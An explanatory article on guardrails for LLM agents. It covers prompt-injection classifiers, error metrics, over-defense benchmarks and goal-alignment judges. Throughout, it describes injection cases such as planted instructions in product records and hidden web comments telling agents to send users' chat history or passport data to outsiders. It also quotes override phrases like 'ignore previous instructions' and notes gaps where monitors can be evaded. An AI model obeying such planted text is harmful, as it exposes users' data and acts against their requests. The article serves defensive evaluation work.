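# Automated guardrail scoring of language model outputs for prompt injection, personal data and instruction adherence

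## What a guardrail score is and how its errors are counted

A guardrail is an automated check outside a language model that scores a piece of text or a proposed action and triggers a set response when the score is high enough. Companies put guardrails around applications built on large language models (LLMs), including agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. Guardrails cover risks such as prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. They also cover the exposure of personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), which identifies a person alone or in combination with other information. Guardrails can also score instruction adherence, which is how well an output meets the requirements of the user and of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Microsoft offers checks for all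 three in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, though it still labels the personal-data and adherence checks as previews.

### One request, four places to check

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to cancel order 123 and issue a refund. That message is the first text a guardrail can read. An injection check applies because the customer may be an attacker and may add a line telling the agent to ignore the refund policy. A personal-data check can also apply, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail library lists masking personal data as a typical step before the model runs. Instruction adherence can't be scored yet, because the message is part of the standard that later steps are scored against.

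The agent then looks up the order, and the shop's database returns a record with a product name, an address and a payment status. This record is a tool output, and a stranger may have written part of it. It enters the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the customer's words. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built this case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents, by appending attack instructions to product names, which sellers write on a marketplace. Injection that arrives through a document, web page or tool is called indirect, and the point where a tool output enters the context is the natural place to look for it. A personal-data check is also useful here if the record holds more than the request needs.

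Next the model proposes a tool call to cancel order 123. Nothing has happened to the order yet, so a check can still prevent harm. The usual test is whether the call follows from what the user asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes a weather lookup plus a money transfer to an unknown recipient. The transfer fails the test whether an injection or a model error caused it, so the check covers both injection and instruction adherence. Tool calls can also leak personal data. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that checks on the model's prompts and replies don't examine tool parameters. A customer's details could therefore reach an outside service without appearing in a reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows how to pause the run until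 a person approves a step like cancelling an order.

The last text to check is the reply to the customer. Personal-data and adherence checks both apply, because the reply might disclose another customer's address or promise a refund that the operator's policy forbids. An injection classifier is less useful here. Mend, a software security company, marks its own as not applicable to model output because injected instructions appear in the prompt and not in the response. That is right for a detector that searches for instruction-like text. An injection can still spoil the reply, and some of the attacks Liu tested are meant only to do that, for instance by making the agent answer in reversed text. But such a reply breaks an instruction without containing an injected one, so the adherence check is more likely to catch it.

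An injection check on "outputs" therefore mostly covers tool outputs and proposed actions. The terms are inconsistent because a tool's output is also the model's next input. OpenAI's library lists the check on proposed calls under "output guardrail" and the check on returned data under "pre-flight guardrail". Vendors also divide the sequence differently. Foundry has the four points above, while a Microsoft specification for agent runtimes has eight, including the agent's startup and shutdown. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds separate stages for retrieved documents and conversation flow.

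When several agents share a job in OpenAI's agent toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool calls made by agents in between are not checked unless the developer attaches a check to the tool itself.

### Detector, score, threshold and fallback

Product pages tend to use the word "guardrail" to cover four things: a detector, its score, a threshold and a fallback. The detector produces the score, often a number between 0 and 1. The system flags any output that scores at or above the threshold. The fallback is what the system does after a flag or when the detector fails.

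For each action, OpenAI's prompt injection check returns a confidence score, the threshold the developer configured, and a yes-or-no flag as separate fields. In the documentation's sample, an ordinary weather lookup has a confidence of 0.1 against a threshold of 0.7. Separate settings control what happens when the check flags a call or crashes. By default, the OpenAI library blocks a flagged call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, while a stricter setting halts the run. If the detector crashed, the default as of November 2025 was to continue as though it had flagged nothing.

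A team that sees too many blocked replies may need a better detector, a higher threshold or a gentler fallback, but it cannot tell which from the number of blocked replies. The direction of a threshold also causes confusion. Microsoft's documentation for its hate and violence filters calls the setting that flags low severity and above the least restrictive, although that setting flags the most content.

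Detectors come in three kinds. A rule matches fixed patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions" or the format of a card number. A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmless and offending text, and is usually much smaller than the model it guards. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to check whether an output meets a stated criterion.

Rules, classifiers and judges produce scores differently. A rule can return yes or no, or it can add up weights. The rule-based score in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override earlier instructions and 3.1 for an imitation of a system message, and it can subtract 1.2 for signs of a harmless research or classroom setting. A classifier computes a number for each class. With a judge, Liu used the probability that the model gave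 to "Yes" relative to "No" as the first token of its answer, while OpenAI's check has the judge return a confidence along with its verdict. None of these numbers can be read as the probability of a violation until someone has compared it with observed frequencies.

The families also differ in speed and in the share of attacks they block. In September 2026, Red Hat, the software company, tested a rule and a classifier on the same set of attack and harmless prompts. The rule blocked 16.5% of the attacks with a median delay of about 14 milliseconds, and the classifier blocked 82.3% with a median delay of 45 milliseconds. OpenAI reports a median delay of about 1.5 seconds for the default judge in its injection check, which reads whole agent conversations.

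### Recall, false positives and precision

Counting a guardrail's errors requires labelled test cases. In OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, each test case is a text with an expected answer for each guardrail. For example, a sentence that gives someone's email address is a violation for the personal-data check but not for the content-moderation check. The invented counts below show a service's 100,000 outputs from one day, sorted by detector score.

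| Score | Violations | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 30 | 909 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.7 | 7 | 8,991 |
| Below 0.3 | 3 | 89,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are true violations, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. With the threshold at 0.7, the system flags everything in the top two rows, which is 90 violations and 999 harmless outputs. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of violations flagged, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs flagged, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true violations, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

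People often confuse the last two. In this table the FPR is 1%, but 92% of the flags are false, because the FPR divides the false flags by all harmless outputs, which far outnumber the flags.

An operating point is the pair of recall and FPR at a given threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives the detector 60% recall and an FPR of 0.09%, while lowering it to 0.3 gives 97% recall and an FPR of 10%. The best choice depends on how much harm a missed violation and a false flag each do. Either figure isn't useful without the other, which Red Hat illustrates with a one-line guardrail that blocks every prompt and so scores 100% on a test set made up entirely of attacks.

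AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless output, with ties counting half. For the table, AUROC is about 0.98. It would be the same if violations were ten times as common, provided their scores had the same distribution, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence. Akinrele and Gowda distinguish how well a detector ranks outputs, which AUROC measures, from how well it decides what to allow or block, because a detector that ranks well on average can still block too many legitimate messages at any threshold low enough to catch attacks.

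### When violations are rare, most flags are false

The dependence of precision on prevalence follows from counting. Take N outputs. The violations among them number prevalence × N, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The harmless outputs number (1 − prevalence) × N, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its FPR. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

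precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

In the example, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through the same figures for fraud attempts that use faked video or voice.

Half of the flags would be correct if there were only 90 false ones to match the 90 true ones. At the same recall, that takes an FPR of 90 in 99,900, or about 0.09%, eleven times lower than before. Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 violations at an FPR of 1% would still have a precision of only 9%. Writing the formula as odds makes the reason clearer. The ratio of true to false flags equals the ratio of violations to harmless outputs multiplied by recall / FPR. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the detector improves them ninetyfold, to about 1 to 11.

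The precision of published detectors falls as attacks become rarer, as the formula predicts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned an injection classifier that scores above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and recall, on data like its training data. They calculated that its precision would be 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack, 0.431 with 99 and 0.070 with 999. Red Hat's classifier has a precision of 0.979 on a roughly balanced test set, where it wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless prompts. At the same error rates but with one attack per thousand prompts, the formula gives a precision of about 0.035.

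A test set made up mostly of attacks makes a detector look even better. OpenAI benchmarked its injection check on 1,486 attacks and 97 harmless cases. The default judge model has a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall, yet its recall at an FPR of 1% is zero. That precision works out to two false flags among the 97 harmless cases, which is an FPR of 2.1%. Even one false flag would exceed 1%, so recall at a 1% FPR has to be measured at a threshold with no false flags, and at any such threshold the judge caught no attacks. If one case in a thousand were an attack, an FPR of 2.1% would put the judge's precision below 5%. The true FPR could be well above or below 2.1%, though, because the test had so few harmless cases.

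Test sets in this field normally contain a large share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also included harmless cases, and no evaluation varied the share. In the paper's own tests, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

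The formula rests on the assumption that recall and FPR stay the same when prevalence changes. They do if the harmless traffic stays similar, but an FPR is an average over the harmless cases the testers chose. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks held at 2%, its precision was 0.117 when the harmless sessions were only ordinary ones and 0.039 when they were only hard negatives. An FPR from a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a bank's or a retailer's own traffic, and the precision calculated from it is even weaker evidence.

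The share of harmless tasks stopped can be much higher than the share of harmless outputs flagged, because an agent may read several tool outputs during one task and a single false flag can stop it. Liu ran one widely used classifier, ProtectAI v2, over the harmless tool outputs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and travel booking. It flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The tasks averaged about three and a half outputs each. Even at a false positive rate of 1% per output, a harmless task with twenty tool outputs has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

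## Classifiers that look for injected instructions in text

Many small classifiers score a tool output before it enters an agent's context. They are easy to adopt because they need no change to the agent or its model and can run in under a tenth of a second. Most are encoders, language models that convert text into numbers for classification and don't write text. Many have excellent scores on public benchmarks, but those scores are a poor guide to how a classifier performs inside an agent. False flags from one such classifier, ProtectAI v2, would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

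### How a tool output becomes a score

Two typical examples are Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, which Li, Liu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name. Both start from versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa encoder and classify text as harmless or malicious.

Suppose a shop's database returns a product record to a support agent. A tokenizer cuts the record into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The encoder then computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for every token. Each vector depends on the tokens on both sides, so "ignore" has one vector in a review that tells shoppers to ignore the size chart and another in a command to ignore all previous instructions. A final layer takes the vector at the start of the text, which represents the whole text, and turns it into two numbers called logits. With m for the malicious class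 and b for the harmless one, the score is:

score = e^m / (e^m + e^b)

If m is 2 and b is −1, the score is 0.95. In the sample code in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a sentence that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000.

Both classifiers accept at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 400 words of English. For longer inputs, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends splitting the text and scanning the pieces in parallel. The output's score is then usually the highest score among the pieces. If a 1,300-token output is split into three pieces that score 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, the output scores 0.97. Averaging the scores would give 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5, and the injection would get through because of the harmless text around it.

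Taking the maximum makes false flags more likely on long outputs, because each extra piece is another chance for one. Splitting can also cut an injected instruction in two, so some detectors use overlapping pieces. The setup in PIGuard's documentation drops everything after the first 512 tokens, so later text has no effect on the score unless the developer adds splitting.

The training labels determine what the score measures. Meta counts a text as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful.

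The second version also added a penalty to the training objective that discourages very large logits on harmless examples. On Meta's private test of jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules), AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but recall at a 1% FPR rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. The two versions rank texts almost equally well on average, but only the second scores nearly all harmless texts below the attacks.

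### Words, structure and learned features

Older and simpler detectors use only the words in a text. A common method is TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in the text and the rarer it is in other texts. A logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient it has learned for that word and adds up the results. This makes it easy to look up why a text scored high. In the word-based detector that Shire and Kim trained, "tool" has a coefficient of 5.9, "disregard" 5.2, "system" 5.1 and "instructions" 4.5.

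The same coefficients explain its mistakes. A question about why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt scored 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850. Both are harmless, but they share vocabulary with attacks.

Structural rules look for the form of an attack, such as a command to drop earlier instructions or a fake system message. In an example from Akinrele and Gowda, a prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and encrypt a secret word in base64 scores 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding request and 2.0 because the two occur together, for a total of 8.4. A prompt that asks the model to play a criminal and describe a phishing attack by text message scores only 0.9. That request may be harmful, but it doesn't try to override anything, so a different guardrail has to catch it.

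An encoder can in principle do better than either method because its vectors depend on context. Whether it does so in practice depends on its training. If nearly every training example with the word "ignore" is an attack, the word alone is enough to classify the examples correctly, and training gives the encoder little reason to use anything else. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, an earlier version of the PIGuard paper, gave ProtectAI v2 the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The classifier called it an injection, with most of its attention weight on "ignore". (The second author is Xiaogeng Liu; the tests on AgentDojo are by Zhuowen Liu.)

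### Over-defense

Over-defense means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure it. They ranked words by frequency in two collections, one of injections and one of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one of these trigger words, a third with two and a third with three.

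Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so any flag is a false positive. The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of them, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general safety model, flagged only one sentence, but it caught just 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other test sets. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect NotInject score, so the score is of little use without recall on real attacks.

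Li and Liu also tried to remove the bias. They trained a classifier and ran every token in its vocabulary through it one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as an attack. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with the sentences added to its training data. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while recall rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new sentences lowered the FPR only to 32%.

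This is an improvement on NotInject, but the same model wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, each time by combining one, two or three trigger words. The classifier may have learned to recognise that kind of sentence. Shire and Kim tested this possibility with their own classifiers and two sets of harmless prompts about security. They wrote 600 of the prompts themselves and selected another 872 by topic from public collections of chats and instructions. Two people checked whether 200 prompts from the combined set were harmless and agreed on 199 of them.

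Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier, the one with an F1 above 0.98, wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts, 48% of the prompts they had written and 31% of those from public collections. Adding 419 harmless security prompts to the training data cut the FPR on the written set to 0.1%, but the FPR on the public set stayed at 31%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. They did not try adding training prompts from sources like the public ones, which might work better. For now, a low FPR on specially written prompts is weak evidence that a classifier can handle real questions about security.

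Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because about a third of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9, well inside the range of real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of classifier and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or more, DeBERTa's lowest FPR averaged 23%.

Precision can be much lower for a company whose users often discuss security. When one input in ten is an attack, DeBERTa's precision is 0.893 if the harmless inputs are ordinary traffic, but it would be about 0.25 if they all resembled the public security prompts. Shire and Kim's smaller classifier, DistilBERT, has a precision of 0.813 on ordinary traffic.

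Newer models over-defend less on NotInject, but some still flag harmless sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and two other models flagged nothing. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar bias in language models that are themselves fine-tuned to resist injections. Adding a single trigger token raised their false refusals by up to 50%.

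### The best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda trained several kinds of detectors on the same 694 prompts. They used word-based detectors, structural rules, two encoders (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), and a semantic detector that applies logistic regression to a fixed numerical summary of a text's meaning. They also combined some of the other detectors with the structural rules. They tested them all on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three collections from other sources. For each test, the table shows the result of the best detector they trained, averaged over three random splits of the data. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts.

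| Test set | Highest macro-F1 | Highest recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training sources | RoBERTa, 0.95 | DeBERTa, 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.75 | RoBERTa with structural rules, 46% |
| Injections and NotInject sentences | Word-based, 0.81 | DeBERTa, 35% |
| Qualifire, a general injection benchmark | Semantic with structural rules, 0.73 | RoBERTa with structural rules, 12% |

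No detector is best on both measures in any row. The word-based detector did well on the NotInject test because the test's injections had a distinctive vocabulary. When Akinrele and Gowda added hand-written flags for phrases typical of attacks, the detector's recall on that test at a 1% false positive rate fell from 23% to 1%, presumably because the flags also match NotInject's harmless sentences.

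ProtectAI v2, tested without retraining, varied just as much across test sets. On NotInject, it caught none of the injections at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. On Qualifire, it caught 33% at a 5% FPR, slightly more than any detector trained in the same study.

The word-based detector also ranked prompts better than DeBERTa on the NotInject test, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.88, although DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% FPR. The two measures disagree because AUROC averages over all harmless texts, while recall at a 1% FPR depends on the few that score highest. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack. AUROC is then 0.98, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags 2% of harmless texts, so recall at a 1% FPR is zero.

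The exact figures in the table are somewhat uncertain. Only 190 of the 694 training prompts were harmless, and DeBERTa's 35% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits. The held-out test contained just 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR there meant no false flags. The tests also define attacks differently. A request for something harmful is not an injection unless it also tries to override someone's instructions, so some of the changes in ranking come from differences in the task. Still, a team that used one of these tests to choose a detector would often have chosen the wrong one for another test.

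### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

All of these tests use prompts or single sentences, while a detector inside an agent mostly scores database records, lists and short confirmations. Liu tested fifteen detectors on such text. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, which produced 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks. The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

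Liu created injected outputs by placing attack text wherever an attacker could plausibly write and repeating the calls. Liu then labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. Searching outputs for the attack text had mislabelled many injected outputs as harmless, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks of long text when it formats an output. With those labels, correct detections would have been counted as false positives.

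Liu also tested two LLM judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which received the user's request with each tool output. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code answers with inserted attacks. The table shows results for six of the detectors and both judges, with false flags at each detector's default threshold and recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
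|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
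| Llama judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has the highest recall on BIPIA and almost the lowest on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. Many of these false positives score as high as the attacks; a message confirming a password update, for example, scores 1.00. Raising the threshold enough to lower the FPR to 1% therefore removes nearly all the correct detections too.

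Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For recall, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For false positives, τ between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. So a detector that flags too many harmless outputs in one agent is likely to do so in another, but good recall in one agent does not guarantee good recall elsewhere.

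A classifier's false-positive rate on ordinary prose does not help predict its rate on τ-bench outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs.

The recall figures are imprecise because an FPR of 1% on AgentDojo's 585 harmless outputs allows only five false flags, so a handful of unusual outputs can shift the threshold a lot. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's recall runs from 27% to 75%. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors, since a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

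### Why the form of the training text matters

PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half. Liu's main results use only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in PIGuard's data. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and are inserted into the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's recall was 97.9% with both halves and 95.1% with only the unseen half, so excluding the training half made little difference.

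PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine, so training on the words of an attack evidently did not help it find them in a database record.

The Horizon-Labs detector, by contrast, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. Those datasets consist of instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the same form of text the agent benchmarks use.

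This is good evidence that form matters more than overlap in wording, but not that form explains everything. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although Meta does not report training it on agent data. The detectors differ in size, design and many other ways besides their training text, and most developers publish too little for anyone to check. The comparison within PIGuard is the cleanest evidence, but only nine of its attacks were new to the classifier.

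Formatting affects false positives. AgentDojo's records label each value with a key, such as "message" in the password confirmation. When Liu removed the keys and left the values, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Sheltron accepts a tag for a text's source, and tagging τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. Developers can make such changes without retraining the detector. But they don't make a poorly suited detector effective. With the keys removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR.

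A company can repeat the replay with its own agent by running known tool calls on clean data, then counting how many outputs each detector flags and how many tasks those flags would stop. This test requires no attacks and is more useful than a published false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on which attacks the testers plant. All these studies use fixed attacks, so their results overstate how many attacks a detector would catch from an attacker who adapts to it.

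Some injections are hard for nearly every detector to catch. BIPIA includes attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these after training on BIPIA's data, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The low scores are partly due to how an attack is defined. Meta doesn't count a sentence as malicious if it asks for an extra task without mentioning earlier instructions, which partly explains Prompt Guard 2's recall of 10.4% on BIPIA.

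The judges have a similar limit. Liu asked the Qwen judge whether the tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks, but only 1% of the attacks that change how the agent answers the user's own question. Liu tried only one prompt, and the judge might catch more of these attacks if asked a broader question, though probably with more false flags. For injections that lead to a tool call, a check can instead compare the proposed action with the user's request, without having to recognise the injected text.

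## Checks on whether an agent's actions follow from the user's request

A goal-alignment check gives an LLM judge the user's request and the agent's next action, and the judge decides whether the action serves the request. If a user asks an agent to cancel order 123 and refund the customer, the agent has to look up the order, cancel it and return the money. If it also tries to email the shop's customer list to a stranger, that action is wrong whatever text caused it, and the check is meant to catch it.

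*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this check. A language model lists the user's tasks and every instruction that appears later, whether in a tool output, in the agent's plan or as a tool call. The model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each task. The system treats an instruction as misaligned only if its scores add up to 0, so any plausible contribution is enough for it to pass. It stops misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent what the user asked for. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, one common attack succeeded 47.7% of the time without a defense and 2.1% with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent also completed more of the users' tasks, 69.8% with Task Shield and 50.1% without a defense.

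The approach can catch attacks that contain no suspicious wording. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel site's response says that an agent will plan the vacation better if it first sends the customer's passport scans and card details to an outside address. A classifier trained to find explicit overrides may miss this attack because the text contains no instruction to ignore anything. A judge that sees the upload can recognise that planning a vacation doesn't require sending this data to a stranger.

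### OpenAI's check, step by step

OpenAI's check runs before and after each tool call. The judge first infers the user's goal from the conversation, which in the weather example is to learn the weather in Tokyo. By default, the judge receives only the last ten turns, so its input may omit a request made earlier in a long session.

The judge then compares the goal with the proposed weather lookup and money transfer. It is supposed to flag unrelated calls and harmful operations that nobody requested, such as deleting files, but not a reasonable step just because a better one exists. The judge returns its confidence that the action is misaligned. The lookup scores 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.7, while the transfer triggers the guardrail.

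After a tool has run, the judge compares the returned data with the same goal. In the documentation's second example, the weather tool returns the temperature along with the user's bank balance and recent transactions. The guardrail blocks this output even though it contains no instruction. This half of the check therefore partly tests for leaked data, and it can catch a badly built tool as well as an attack.

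These checks slow the agent down. An agent that makes three tool calls needs six checks. The default judge, gpt-4.1-mini, takes a median of 1.5 seconds per check, so six checks add about nine seconds if they run one after another. One check in twenty takes more than 2.5 seconds. With GPT-5, the median is 4 seconds. The judge can also write out its reasoning, but OpenAI leaves this off by default because omitting it cuts the median delay by 40% on average.

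### A high AUROC with no recall at a 1% false positive rate

OpenAI first tested the check on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations it had built itself, half of which contained a misaligned action. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also fetches the user's bank accounts. At a false positive rate of 1%, gpt-4.1-mini caught 98.6% of the misaligned cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano caught none at that rate, despite an AUROC of 0.943.

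OpenAI also published the small model's precision at three levels of recall, which is enough to work out its false flags.

| Recall | Precision | False flags among 500 harmless conversations | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.982 | about 7 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.845 | about 83 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.695 | about 208 | 42% |

With 500 harmless conversations, an FPR of 1% allows five false flags. The model catches 80% of the misaligned cases with about seven false flags but none with five, probably because of tied scores. A judge tends to give its confidence as a round number, so hundreds of conversations can share the top score. Suppose 400 misaligned conversations and seven harmless ones all score 1.0. A threshold of 1.0 flags all 407, and no higher threshold is available, so the operating point jumps from no flags to 80% recall at an FPR of about 1.5%. The ties have little effect on AUROC because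 it averages over all the harmless conversations.

The zero therefore means that a developer who needs fewer false flags can't get them by raising the threshold, though the small model may still be able to recognise a misaligned action.

OpenAI has since replaced this benchmark with the one with only 97 harmless cases, on which the default judge also has zero recall at a 1% FPR. Tied scores are probably the cause there too, since the judge's precision is identical at 80%, 90% and 95% recall. The new benchmark is also harder. At 95% recall, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged about seven of its 97 harmless cases, which come from AgentDojo, but only about one of the 500 harmless synthetic conversations in the old benchmark. Scores on the old benchmark were probably near-perfect largely because its misaligned actions were so obvious.

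### Should the judge read the injected text?

OpenAI's judge reads tool outputs, so an attacker who plants text for the agent can also plant text for the judge. AlignmentCheck, a part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, mostly avoids this. Abbasi and colleagues, who ran its released prompt, point out that the prompt includes the name and arguments of each tool call but not the data that the tool returned. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective. The prompt also contains a few worked examples, and the model needs no extra training.

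In one of Meta's examples, a travel-planning agent reads a review site with a hidden comment that tells it to summarise the user's chat history and send it to another site. Prompt Guard scans the page first, and LlamaFirewall drops the page if Prompt Guard detects the attack. Otherwise the comment enters the agent's context, but AlignmentCheck can still halt the agent when it switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, before it sends anything.

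The main benefit is that an attacker can't address the judge directly. The wording and format of the injection also matter much less than they do for a text classifier. The protection is incomplete because an agent may repeat injected text in its reasoning or copy it into the arguments of a tool call.

A judge that receives only the user's request and the agent's action lacks context. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list, which a tool returns with the item "Pay electricity bill". The tool output legitimately sets the task, but the request and the payment alone don't show whether the payment came from the list or from an attacker.

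When its simpler rules can't settle a case, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead gives its judge a short excerpt of any untrusted text that supplied an argument, such as an account number. Tags mark the excerpt as data, and the judge's instructions are to treat any command inside the tags as a sign of attack. Seeing the excerpt lets the judge check whether an account number came from the ordinary content of an email or from a planted command, but it also means that an attacker's text can reach the judge.

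*PlanGuard* (2026) keeps untrusted text away from a planner, which sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. The planner lists the calls that the task should need. PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless. This works best when the user's request settles the steps in advance, because the planner can't foresee details that the agent has to look up, such as the amount due on an electricity bill.

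Open-ended tasks are a serious problem for this kind of design. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, reports that one defense with a static plan let no attacks succeed but completed no tasks. Defenses that update their plans did better but still lost a lot of useful work.

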